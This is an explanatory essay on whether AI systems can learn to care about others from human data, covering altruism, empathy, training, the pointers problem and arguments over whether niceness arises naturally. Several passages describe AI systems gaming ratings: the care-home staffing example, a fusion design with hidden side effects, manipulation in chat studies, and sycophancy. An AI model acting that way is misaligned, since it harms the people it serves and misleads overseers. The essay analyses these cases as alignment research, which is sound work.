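# Whether AI Systems Can Learn to Care About Others' Welfare from Human Data

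## What it means for an AI to care about someone else

Large language models are the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of people who want good things for others. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether a system trained this way could come to want good things for others too, or would learn only to talk as caring people do. The companies that build these systems already use the word "care". Anthropic, which makes Claude, wants it to speak to users "from a place of genuine care", and *Who gets to define care in the age of AI* (2026), an expert comment from the University of Oxford, raises the question of whether such language reflects real concern.

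Predicting what will comfort someone, and then comforting them, is not enough to show that you care about them. A patient lies awake, frightened, the night before an operation. A nurse, a con artist who has been courting her by text message, and a language model on her phone each predict exactly which words would comfort her and offer them, and she calms down. Most people would readily say that the nurse may well care about her and that the con artist does not. What else would have to be true of the language model before we said that it cared?

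*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a review of fifteen studies from 2023 and 2024, found that in thirteen of them raters scored chatbots' replies as more empathic than clinicians'. The pooled gap was roughly two points on a ten-point scale, though the raters saw only text and were standing in for patients. Language models can also win the kind of trust that a con artist exploits. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 people chat for a week with two partners they believed were human, one a human operator and the other a language model. The participants trusted the model more and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human operators'. A week of warm and well-judged messages therefore doesn't show whether the sender cares about the person, means to exploit them, or has neither motive.

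### Wanting someone's good for its own sake

Caring about someone, in the sense that matters for this dispute, means wanting her welfare for its own sake and not only as a means to something else. Her welfare is how well her life goes for her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains wanting something "for its own sake" through chains of desire. Someone who wants an espresso and believes the best one is on Main Street comes to want to go to Main Street. Her desire to go there is instrumental, because she has it only for what it leads to. Every such chain must end somewhere, and the desire at its end is called ultimate. On this standard account, a person is altruistic if an ultimate desire for another's well-being at least sometimes moves her. If the nurse cares, her chain ends with a desire for the patient's well-being. The con artist wants the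 patient calm so that she will trust him, and wants her trust so that he can reach her savings.

The nurse is also paid, but she can still care, because one act can have several motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* describes a driver who slows down near playing children partly for their sake and partly to avoid legal trouble. Her caution is still altruistic. Care also does not require sacrifice. Someone too ill to use a theatre ticket may give it away purely for another person's benefit and lose nothing.

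It also matters for whose sake something is desired. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, argues that a desire has four parts, which he writes D(A, x, s, t): an agent A desires that x come about, with strength s, for the sake of a target t. A father may want his daughter to win a prize for her sake or for his own. These are different desires, even if the agent, object and strength are the same. The distinction is useful here even for those who don't accept that the target is a basic part of desire. A system might have calm patients as an ultimate goal, but not for any patient's sake. Sedating a patient would then satisfy that goal just as well as giving the patient good reason to feel safe.

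Useful service is the most common thing that resembles care without amounting to it. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that helpful acts also occur in paid and transactional relationships, so care must lie in the motive. In *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, the philosopher Grace Helton (2026) distinguishes caring about someone from being disposed to give care. She grants that a chatbot has something of this disposition, since its reassuring words benefit people, but denies that it cares about anyone. Some apparent service does not benefit people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* reports that a system built to make users feel understood may confirm what they already think, including thoughts that are harming them.

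Obedience also differs from care. If the model comforts the patient only because it was instructed to, its concern is with the instruction, and it would frighten her if instructed to. People can likewise act from duty without care. A man may return a borrowed book on time because he promised to, without any thought for the lender's good.

Someone may help others to get a reward, or because past rewards taught her to care about them. Suppose that a child's parents praise her for kindness until she is kind even when nobody is looking and expects nothing for it. Praise shaped her, but it is no longer what she wants. On the standard account, her kindness is altruistic because altruism depends on what a desire is for, regardless of where it came from. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz think that the origin should matter too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,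 they classify a desire for another's good that reward has instilled as "non-classically" altruistic, because the learner acquired it by benefiting from it. On either view, a history of reward does not by itself rule out care, which is directly relevant to language models because their developers train them partly with rewards.

### Understanding a feeling and being moved by it

The nurse, the con artist and the model share cognitive empathy, the understanding of what another being feels or wants. Affective empathy is being moved by what another being feels. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two meta-analyses that found deficits of both kinds in psychopathy, with somewhat larger ones in affective empathy, although psychologists have often proposed that psychopaths lack only affective empathy. In *Cold hearts and dark minds*, Shukla and Upadhyay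 (2025) pooled fourteen studies of 5,328 people without a clinical diagnosis. Psychopathic traits correlated with affective empathy at −0.35 (on a scale where 0 is no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). Machiavellianism, a taste for cold manipulation, correlated with affective empathy at −0.29 and with cognitive empathy at only −0.09. Manipulators with perfect insight and no feeling are therefore probably rarer than stories suggest. However, these are correlations among people, and they don't limit how far the two capacities might separate in a system built differently.

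Affective empathy also differs from care. A nurse overwhelmed by a patient's fear may leave the room to relieve her own distress. Psychologists call this reaction personal distress and distinguish it from empathic concern, which is directed at the other person.

Language models can write what an empathic person would write. The psychologist Mark Thornton, quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, explains this skill by the wisdom of the crowd. When a large crowd at a livestock fair guesses the weight of a cow, the errors cancel and the average beats most of the guesses. Likewise, a model trained on the comforting words of millions of people may write better ones than most of those people would. "We are getting a synthesis of human empathy," he says, and not empathy from the AI. If his explanation is right, a system can write excellent words of comfort without caring about anyone,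 but the explanation doesn't rule out that it cares.

### Motives and fitness

Biologists call an organism altruistic when its behaviour lowers its own expected number of offspring and raises that of others. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for members of their group that failed to feed that night, and sterile worker ants spend their lives tending the queen's offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that altruism in this biological sense doesn't require an intention, or even a mind.

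The biologist William Hamilton showed how natural selection can favour such behaviour. A gene for helping can spread when

b > c / r

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, both in terms of offspring, and r is their degree of relatedness. For full siblings r is ½, so the benefit must exceed twice the cost; for full cousins it is ⅛, and the benefit must exceed eight times the cost.

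Psychological altruism is an ultimate desire for another's good. It neither follows from biological altruism nor conflicts with it. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson use the example of parents, who may well have evolved an ultimate desire for their children's welfare. A parent with this desire is a psychological altruist but typically not a biological one, because helping her child usually raises her own fitness. "Selfish" genes therefore need not produce selfish motives. Psychologists have tried to determine by experiment whether people have ultimate desires for others' good.

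### Welfare and values

Another agent's values are what she wants or would endorse, and these can differ from her welfare. Suppose the frightened patient is about to donate a kidney to a stranger. She has thought about it for a year and wants to do it, though her own life would probably go somewhat better if she kept the kidney. A nurse who cared only about her welfare would try to talk her out of it, while a nurse who gave weight to her values would help her go through with it.

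If a person's welfare consisted simply in getting what she wants, the donation would be good for the donor merely because she wanted it, and it would be no sacrifice at all, which few people believe. Barrett, who defends a desire theory of welfare, avoids this result by counting only what a person wants for her own sake. The donor wants the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so on his view, too, she values more than her own welfare.

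The words "or would endorse" are there because people also have desires about their desires. A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish that he did not. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) calls such wishes "higher order" desires, a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, and treats attention to them as part of real care. These desires make a person's values harder to infer from behaviour, and specifying those values for a machine is a separate difficulty.

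The two aims are often hard to tell apart in practice. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) is a study of how language models treat one another. It distinguishes regard for another's experiences from regard for another's preferences, but measures them together because a single act of sharing can serve both. Anthropic seems to want Claude both to genuinely care about users and to respect them as adults who can decide what is good for them. With the kidney donor, a system might have to choose between the two. A system that wanted people's welfare but gave their values no weight could overrule them for their own good.

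### Three senses of the question

Asking whether an AI cares about others can mean asking whether it reliably acts for their good, including in unfamiliar situations, when nobody is checking, and when it has to give something up. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, uses "want" in this purely behavioural sense, to describe systems that tend to bring about particular outcomes.

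Asking whether a model cares can also mean asking what produces its conduct. Text sets off patterns of numerical activity inside a language model, and researchers call the patterns that stand for things in the world representations. Suppose the model has a representation of how well the patient is doing. That representation might drive the reply, so that changing it would change what the model writes, or the reply might come from something simpler, such as a habit of following sad words with kind ones. Two models could differ in this respect and still behave alike most of the time, and the difference might show only with a patient who sounds cheerful while her condition is getting worse. Cassel and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not settle the matter. A model that adds protections for the subject of an experiment may be concerned for that subject, or it may have a general aversion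 to anything that resembles harm.

Finally, one can ask whether the AI feels anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, treat AI agents' desires separately from their capacity for pleasure, and most of the dispute over learned care likewise concerns conduct and its causes. But feeling matters a good deal to some objectors. Helton holds that language models cannot care because they lack consciousness and passions, and she is inclined to think that desire itself requires sensations, pleasures and pains. If she is right, whether an AI can have motives depends on whether it can feel. *Artificial Persons* (2026) draws on an opposing tradition, citing the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that emotions are judgments of value. She remarks in passing that bodiless gods could "care deeply about something in the world" if they had the right thoughts and intentions.

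### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a set of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes training as the repeated adjustment of these weights to improve a numerical score. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so what the score measures matters a great deal. What it measures changes from one stage of training to the next.

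In pretraining, the network learns to predict text, most of it written by people. It reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Its penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the one that came next. The penalty is close to zero when p is close to one and grows without limit as p approaches zero. It does not depend on anyone's welfare, but predicting well what a widow will write in her next letter may require some grasp of grief. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a network learns in this way to simulate many characters, and the text it learns from includes con artists as well as nurses.

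Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant with a stable character. Marks and colleagues think it brings out and refines one of the predictor's many characters. Part of post-training is imitation learning, in which people write example answers and the network learns to answer as they would. Another part is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from reward. The model generates answers, a rule called the reward function scores them, and the training procedure shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores may come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs, or from human judgment. When they come from human judgment, people typically compare pairs of answers, and developers train another model to predict which answer people would prefer.

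"Human data" includes pretraining text, the demonstrations people write, the ratings they give, and their live conversations with the system, which developers may feed back into later training. These carry different information. A rating, for example, records what a person approved of at the time, which may not have been good for her. Models also generate some of the data used after pretraining. In the character training that the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes, developers write out the traits they want, and the model generates questions, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they fit the traits.

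Researchers disagree about what training on human data can achieve. Some hold that it is very hard to make an AI pursue another agent's values, and that a system may learn in great detail what people want without wanting it for them. Others reply that such values can be acquired, since people routinely come to care about one another by learning from experience. Still others object that human care depends on inborn drives, bodies, feelings or relationships that an AI lacks, so human data alone would not teach an AI to care.

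## Why it is hard to specify another agent's values

Aiming an AI at other people's values may be hard even without the difficulties of training. A developer who could install any goal in an AI, and who wanted it to serve the people around it, would still have to specify what in the world it should serve. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, called this the main conceptual barrier to getting AI systems to do what people want. He thinks the hard part is pointing, which means making a particular thing in the world, such as a person's welfare, the object of an AI's motivation.

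### Wanting what nobody can observe

A woman wants her mother, who lives in a care home, to be comfortable. On each visit, she infers a chair, a blanket and a smile from the light and sound that reach her, and from the smile and much else she infers how comfortable her mother is. She does this with a world model, an internal picture of how the world is and how it will respond to actions. Her mother's comfort is a latent variable in that model, which means she infers it and never observes it directly. Wentworth's central claim is that most of what people value consists of such latent variables.

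He makes the claim precise with an idealised person who reasons perfectly from her own model. Call the model M and its variables X. The person chooses the action a that maximises

E_M[u(X) | a]

Here u is the daughter's utility function, which gives each possible state of X a number for how much she wants it. E_M is the average over the states that could follow if she does a, weighted by their probability under M. She can't calculate u(X) because she doesn't know X, so she has to act on an estimate. But she wants u(X) itself to be high. If the staff fool her into thinking that her mother is comfortable, her estimate rises but her mother is no better off.

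People also care about outcomes they will never be able to check. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily somewhere. Most people want strangers on other continents to be happy, but an observer can't infer how much from their choices, since hardly any of those choices affect the strangers.

Even a complete record of someone's choices would leave it open whether she wants the real thing or only the evidence of it. Let o be everything the daughter observes, and define a second utility function

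v(o, a) = E_M[u(X) | o, a]

which scores what she sees and does by what her model would conclude from it. The average of v over everything she might see is exactly E_M[u(X) | a]. A person who wanted only v would therefore make the same choice as the daughter every time. Admittedly v is a contrived thing to want, since it has all her knowledge of what smiles and bruises mean built into it. The difference becomes practical when a helper has options that her model leaves out, such as a way of staging the evidence that she never thought of. A helper that had learned v would have no reason to avoid it.

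### Two policies for a care home

Suppose an AI draws up the staff rota for the mother's care home, and developers train it on ratings from the residents' families. It can spread the staff evenly over the day or move some of them into the two visiting hours. Residents' comfort is on a scale from 0 to 10, and the families accurately report the comfort they see.

| Policy | Comfort in the 2 visiting hours | Comfort in the other 22 hours | Average over the day | Families' rating |
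|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even staffing | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 |
| Staff moved to visiting hours | 9 | 5 | 5.3 | 9 |

The lower average is (2 × 9 + 22 × 5) / 24, or about 5.3. The residents are better off with even staffing, but families rate the other policy higher, so training on their ratings selects the worse policy. This happens even though the families judged what they saw honestly and accurately. Collecting more ratings would not help, because a thousand families would give the same numbers.

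Optimising the ratings harder makes the outcome worse. Suppose each point of comfort gained during visiting hours lowers comfort by a point in every other hour. If the system raises comfort during visits to 7 + k, the rating is 7 + k and the true average is 7 − (5/6)k. At k = 3, the rating is a perfect 10 and the residents' average comfort has fallen to 4.5. Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) treats this effect, known as Goodhart's law, as the reason pointing has to be accurate, since an approximate version of what people value is almost never good enough to optimise. "Almost never" may be too strong, because the ratings would correctly favour any policy that raised comfort at all hours. They fail when the system can raise the comfort families see by lowering the comfort they don't see, and a more capable system will find more ways to do this.

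In an example from Wentworth, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is under way in a distant country, but nobody notices it in the pictures. People rank worlds low when they see mass graves, usually in pictures of news broadcasts, so the AI may conclude that people want mass killing kept out of the news.

Asking people about the plan instead of the result would solve the problem in the care home, because any family that read the second rota would see what was wrong with it. Wentworth argues that this works only when people can foresee what a plan will do and the plan fits concepts they already have. People who lived before modern science, for example, could not have ranked options for genetic engineering.

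### Concepts that do not translate

A person's utility function takes the variables of her own model of the world as inputs, and an AI's model may not contain those variables. This makes it hard for the AI to evaluate a plan whose effects she can't foresee. If it predicts the effects with her model, it will repeat her mistakes. To use its own, better model, it needs a translation from her variables to its own, and there may not be one.

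Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Merely believing that they are happy isn't enough for her. An AI might be able to ignore this value if there are no ghosts, but that is harder in Demski's version, where almost everyone tries to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy and explains honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives in those terms. Someone who learned that there were no ghosts might keep her values and drop the explanation. She might drop every value she had justified by ghosts and keep only those such as pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or she might consider each value and ask whether she would have held it anyway. She may not trust her own first reaction, and even if an AI predicted that reaction perfectly, it would not have established what she would endorse.

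A reader of Demski's post objected that few of a person's values depend on any one concept, so someone who stopped believing in ghosts would still protect her family. The objection is probably right about ghosts, but it is less reassuring for concepts such as comfort or happiness, on which many values depend.

A concept can also be outdated but still refer to something real. Demski notes that many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that reinforce one another, as poor sleep and low mood might, although people talk about it as if it were one hidden condition that causes the symptoms. Suppose people ask an AI to get rid of depression, and the AI models these problems and their links in detail but has no single variable for depression. It could aim to convince people that depression was gone, which would repeat the failure in the care home, or it could fall back on the cruder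 human concept, which would make it worse at helping.

Wentworth exempts an AI that purely imitates people from this problem, because it needs no statement of their values, although it inherits their shortcomings. Pretraining a language model is close to pure imitation. The exemption applies less clearly once developers train the model further on a reward, because they have to decide what the reward should represent.

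### The same behaviour, opposite values

An AI might instead infer people's values from their behaviour. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it infers a reward function from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine a person's values when the person may be irrational.

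They describe a person by two things: a reward function R, which scores outcomes and actions by how much she wants them, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill and all her biases. Her behaviour π is what the planner produces from her reward, so p(R) = π. They even suppose that the AI knows π perfectly and can predict everything she will do. Now define an opposite planner, −p, which does with any reward what p would do with its negative:

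(−p)(R) = p(−R)

Give this planner the negative of her reward, and the two minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Suppose a daughter brings her mother a cake every Sunday. One explanation is that she wants her mother to be happy and is good at choosing how to make her so. Another is that she wants her mother to be miserable and always picks the action that serves this aim worst. Both explanations predict the same behavior, but an AI that accepted the second and tried to help the daughter get what she wants would make her mother miserable.

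The second explanation looks absurd, and the usual way to rule out absurd hypotheses is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By that measure the two explanations are about equally simple, since reversing both signs takes only a few extra symbols. Some useless explanations are simpler than the true one. One is that the daughter has no preferences and just behaves as she does. Another is that her reward is 1 for whatever she happens to do and 0 for everything else, and she always takes the largest immediate reward. These need little more than a description of her behaviour, while the true explanation also has to include how biased she is and in what ways. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently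 more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what someone really prefers would have to include many such quirks.

The claims about simplicity depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but the point about reversed signs is hard to avoid in ordinary languages. The paper offers only informal arguments for its conjecture that the true explanation is much more complex than the useless ones.

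Watching for longer would help with more familiar kinds of ambiguity. An observer who suspects that the daughter brings the cake for the nurses could see whether she still brings it when they are on strike. But no new situation would distinguish an explanation from its mirror image. Yet people regularly interpret one another's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they tend to make, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. They hope that building a few of them into an AI would let it infer the rest from data.

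This problem is less severe for a system that learns from human writing. Novels, letters and court judgments are full of people explaining what others wanted and where they made mistakes, so the text already contains conclusions drawn from the assumptions people share. Speech is also behaviour, however, and an AI could in principle interpret all of it as meaning that people want the opposite of what they say. Someone still has to decide that what people write about motives counts as evidence of motives, but that is far less to build in than a list of human values.

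### Making the unknown goal the objective

A developer who cannot write down a person's values might tell the AI to serve those values and let it learn what they are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalises this idea as a type of game now called an assistance game. If a robot copied the reward function of a person who wants coffee in the morning, it would want coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always to maximise the person's reward, and only its beliefs about that reward change.

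A human and a robot act in a shared world with state s. After each step, both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are their actions and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, but both start from the same probabilities over what θ might be.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an office that needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so she would make two staples if she considered only her own items. But the robot would then infer that she favours staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her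 own items to teach the robot what she wants, and the robot's items are worth 4.1 more. Her teaching and the robot's learning both follow from their shared reward, without being programmed in. In simulations with 500 randomly chosen reward settings, the researchers found that a robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from ones that just did the task well.

Like a caring person, such a system would have an objective that concerns someone else and stays fixed while its understanding of what that person wants improves. But the objective would concern the person's values rather than her welfare, so the system would help the kidney donor donate even if donating made her worse off.

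The game assumes that the human knows exactly what she wants and that it never changes. It also assumes that she and the robot act as if they had agreed in advance how to interpret each other, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open how real people and machines would reach such an agreement. The robot also has to know how her choices depend on what she wants, which is the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's result. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to solve these games. Their method no longer requires the human to be rational, but it does require her to have full information.

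The game also assumes, less visibly, that both players observe the state s, which the reward function takes as input. In the care home, neither the daughter nor the AI observes her mother's comfort, and they may not divide the world into the same variables. The game leaves the robot uncertain about how much the human values each thing, but it assumes that the human and robot agree on what those things are, which is the part Wentworth thinks is hard.

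### Shared concepts and revised concepts

Wentworth himself offers the most hopeful reply, which is that at least some latent variables seem to match structures in the world. Trees share a pattern, so an observer who examines one learns something about the others. Even an alien with a radically different world model could notice the pattern, because it helps to predict things. Wentworth calls such concepts natural abstractions. If most of what people value consists of them, a capable AI should arrive at roughly the same concepts, and translation would fail only in odd cases like ghosts.

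It is hard to say whether welfare is a natural abstraction. A nursing home resident's comfort helps predict how she sleeps, how much she eats and whether she snaps at the nurses, so an AI that modelled her well would probably need some variable like it. But people also use the concept to make judgements, and they disagree about borderline cases, such as whether a heavily sedated resident is comfortable. Prediction alone doesn't settle these cases, since a model can forecast everything a sedated woman will do without classifying her as comfortable or uncomfortable. An AI could therefore agree with people about every ordinary case and still disagree about unusual ones, and strong optimisation tends to push towards unusual cases.

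Demski doubts that faithful translation is the right goal, since there may be no good translation. In his view, a person who wants an AI's help doesn't need it to share her concept of depression. She needs to believe, by her own standards, that its estimates track the truth about depression. Agreement with her own estimates isn't enough, because the AI could achieve that by fooling her. Suppose she meets a psychiatrist who is also trained in philosophy and research psychology, and whose new theory of depression has won a Nobel prize and led to better treatments. She might well trust this doctor's judgement of who is depressed over her own, even though she can't follow how the doctor thinks about depression. Demski proposes that an AI should use models that people would similarly accept as better at tracking what they care about. It would have to learn how people revise their concepts and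 which revisions they regard as improvements. In the example of the ancestors' ghosts, it would help people work out what to keep.

Demski's proposal explains how an AI could know more than the people it serves and still serve their values. But the final test is what those people believe, which the AI can change. Demski considers having the AI serve only the person as she is now, before it has had a chance to influence her. The AI's goal would then shift whenever she changed her mind. He offers this as a compromise and thinks there is probably no perfect solution.

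### What language models changed

Language models already give sensible answers to moral questions, and Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that they should change people's minds about part of the problem. He aimed the argument at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long held that aligning AI with human values is very difficult. In a well-known story by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and a genie throws the mother out of the building. His colleague Nate Soares gave a talk that used an example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room.

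Barnett distinguishes three things an AI might do. It might understand human values internally, with no way for people to access that knowledge, and it could lie or stay silent. It might give people a function they can use to evaluate how good any outcome is. Or it might care about making outcomes good. He claims that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, came close to providing the evaluation function, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as sound as an ordinary person's. He does not claim that GPT-4 cared about making outcomes good. He argues that MIRI had expected the evaluation function to be hard to obtain, so MIRI should acknowledge this progress as good news.

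MIRI's researchers answered that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. Barnett quotes Soares as saying that most of the problem is "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all". The researchers also denied that sound answers to moral questions amount to a specification of value. In their view, a specification has to stay good when a very capable system optimises for it, and ordinary moral judgement doesn't provide one that does.

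The care home example partly supports both sides. If someone described the two rotas in full to a current language model and asked which was better for the residents, it would very likely pick even staffing and explain why. Nobody would have to define comfort for it, and Barnett is right that this once looked like a serious obstacle. But the model judges a description. Given only the families' photographs and reports, it would probably prefer the worse rota, just as the families did, even though they are competent judges of comfort. A system that optimised for the model's judgment would have an incentive to produce situations that sound good when described. Language models have made it much easier to say what people value, but an estimate of a situation can still differ from the situation itself.

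A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording and restated the point more simply. He said that language models generally do what users mean, whereas the older thought experiments had led people to expect AI systems to follow instructions literally, with disastrous results. One reviewer of his post called the question perhaps the most important in the field and thought the discussion had made essentially no progress on it.

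### Finding the variable and caring about it

In the discussion under Wentworth's post, one reader suggested splitting the problem in two. The pointer problem would be to find which variables in an AI's model correspond to the things a person values, and plain English might largely solve it. The motivation problem would be to make the AI care about those variables. The reader imagined a long conversation with an alien, after which human and alien agree completely on what human happiness is and which things in the world count as cases of it, but the alien still doesn't care whether humans are happy. A child who believes in ghosts poses a very different difficulty. The con artist who comforts the frightened patient is like the alien, because he knows what her comfort is but wants her savings.

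Wentworth accepted that alignment involves more than pointing an AI at the right values, but he denied that a request in English is enough to do the pointing. Suppose that developers train an AI to maximise how often he presses a button, and he promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power generator. Even if the AI knows exactly what he means, it will still be willing to give him a design with side effects that he won't notice until he has pressed the button. The AI's model may contain the right variable, but the developers also have to build a training signal that picks out only that variable.

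The same reader used more aliens to show that how precise the signal must be depends on how the AI acquires its motives. An English sentence is enough for an alien that already obeys any command it understands. An alien that learns from rewards needs examples that distinguish the intended goal from everything that resembles it. If only brain surgery could change the alien, the surgeon would have to find the right cluster of neurons. Language models are somewhat like the first alien in that they tend to follow instructions, but they learned to do so through training like the second alien's. If that training included ratings like those in the care home, it would reward comfort during visits as much as comfort at all times, even if the model understood the difference well.

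## Why understanding people's values may not lead to caring about them

An AI could know exactly what people value and still not care whether they get it. For example, it could tell whether a mother is comfortable or only looks comfortable during visits, without caring which is true. In his 2022 essay *Niceness is unnatural*, Nate Soares argued that this is the likely outcome, even if people reward the AI for kindness as it develops.

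Soares is responding to a hopeful view that he tentatively attributes to Wentworth and others. On this view, a young mind may often come to value kindness for its own sake if it lives among agents with their own desires, gains when it treats them well, and loses when it crosses them. Humans offer some evidence for this. They can often tell who is only pretending to care, pretenders do worse as a result, and sociopaths have not taken over the population. Soares accepts that real care is an advantage among humans, but he doubts that an AI would develop it in the same way. He also doubts that any kindness an AI did learn would last once it reflected on its own motives.

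### Other ways to win allies

According to Soares, kindness spread because kind people had more children than their less kind siblings, presumably because others trusted them and allied with them more readily. Adopting some of an ally's goals is one way to earn trust. Soares lists others, such as a long record of honesty, a mind that others can read, or a complete merger with the ally. Humans can't let others inspect their minds, but an AI might be able to. Families at the care home might trust an AI if it had never lied to them and they could check the reasoning behind every rota, even if it didn't want any resident to be comfortable.

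Kinship alone probably can't explain why people are kind to so many others. *Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?*, an essay that restates part of Soares's case, traces human empathy partly to life among relatives. A commenter replied that hunter-gatherer bands had 50 to 100 members, and that two members picked at random were only one or two per cent related. By Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping such a member would spread through kinship only if the benefit were at least 50 to 100 times the cost to the helper. Kindness within the band must mostly have benefited the helper in other ways, which fits Soares's emphasis on allies.

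Readers of *Niceness is unnatural* mainly questioned whether this history is relevant to AI. Some worked on shard theory, an account of how values form from rewards within a single lifetime. They compare training an AI to a child's learning rather than to evolution. One of their reviewers agreed that it would be a "doomed plan" to recreate the pressures that produced human kindness and hope for the same result. But developers who want to copy the result don't need to repeat the process that produced it. Another reader noticed that Soares had written "presumably" about the link between kindness and alliances, and wanted experiments to test that link.

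Soares's point is therefore strongest against a plan to let kindness emerge from cooperation among AIs. A language model doesn't have to reinvent kindness, because its training text is full of descriptions of it. But the point still applies to post-training, because a reward for kind answers goes equally to a model that wants the user to do well, a model that wants approval and a model that follows a rule about tone.

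### The settings of human kindness

Minds that adopt one another's goals can do so in many ways. A man whose friend doesn't repay a loan may or may not lend to him again. He may mind the friend's lie about the money more than the loss, and he may still want the friend to prosper or just wish him no harm. Soares treats such matters as settings: how much of another's aims to adopt, how long to be patient, how to guard against exploitation, which kinds of cheating to notice, and where tolerance ends and friendship begins. He thinks a very different mind would probably have very different settings, and that people wouldn't recognise the result as kindness. People have learned to expect the ways power corrupts them, but a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an AI, and nobody would have known to guard against it.

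A single human motive may depend on many conditions, as care for one's parents shows. In *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares note that nearly every mammal and bird looks after its offspring, but humans are in a small minority of species whose offspring later look after their parents. They explain the human case by group living, large brains that required long childhoods, older children who could help raise their siblings, and grandparents who passed on vital knowledge. None of these conditions is likely to hold for an AI.

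The shard theory reviewer answered that the accidents of human evolution affect human kindness only through the design of the minds they produced, so anyone who knew the design could ignore the accidents. In the same way, an engineer can copy a bridge from its measurements without knowing why the first builder chose that shape. The reviewer also worried much less about matching everyday human niceness than about getting an AI to care about others for their own sake at all. Another reader thought "Niceness is contingent" would be a better title, since niceness appears often and reliably in nature.

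This answer shows that a goal isn't out of reach just because it originated by accident. But it relies on a design that nobody has. One of the commenters was spending 80% of his time trying to work out the innate drives behind human social instincts, and even he would adapt them for an AI instead of copying them. Developers of language models do have an enormous record of how people act on those drives. Novels and advice columns are full of judgements about how long patience should last and which betrayals are unforgivable. A model trained on them has very probably learned these human standards, so Soares's picture of an alien mind filling in the details from nothing fits it poorly. It remains open whether the model applies those standards to its own conduct or only uses them to predict what people will do.

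Wentworth said in the same discussion that he had never meant to claim that human values as a whole are a natural abstraction, a concept that any capable observer would form. He thought niceness and cooperation were more likely candidates, though he was not very confident. He also agreed with Soares that the human versions of both might be specific to an environment made up mainly of human minds.

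### Using one mind to model another

People may understand one another partly by using their own minds as a model. Soares finds this plausible because it saves effort, since machinery that represents one human mind will mostly work for another. It might also explain how people came to model themselves, if their ancestors already tracked their neighbours' minds for tribal politics and then used the same machinery on themselves. On this hypothesis, a daughter who imagines her mother's pain represents it in much the same format as her own, so imagining it hurts her. In an AI, several unrelated parts might together do what pain does in people, and their format might be quite unlike the one the AI uses to represent humans. The AI could then form a detailed picture of someone's suffering without being moved by it.

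Soares offers this as one example of how much can depend on a mind's inner workings, and he says it does not prove that AIs will lack empathy. The shard theory reviewer replied that if empathy depends on shared machinery, developers now know what they need to build. The reviewer also expected AI systems to develop something similar anyway, because machine learning tends to find shortcuts.

Research on language models partly supports this expectation. Marks and colleagues report that models represent the assistant's traits in the same way as those of other characters in their training text. For example, one representation is active when people in a text are being sycophantic, and when researchers strengthen it, the assistant becomes sycophantic too. Marks and colleagues warn that shared representations may be the easiest to interpret, which would lead researchers to overestimate how common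 they are.

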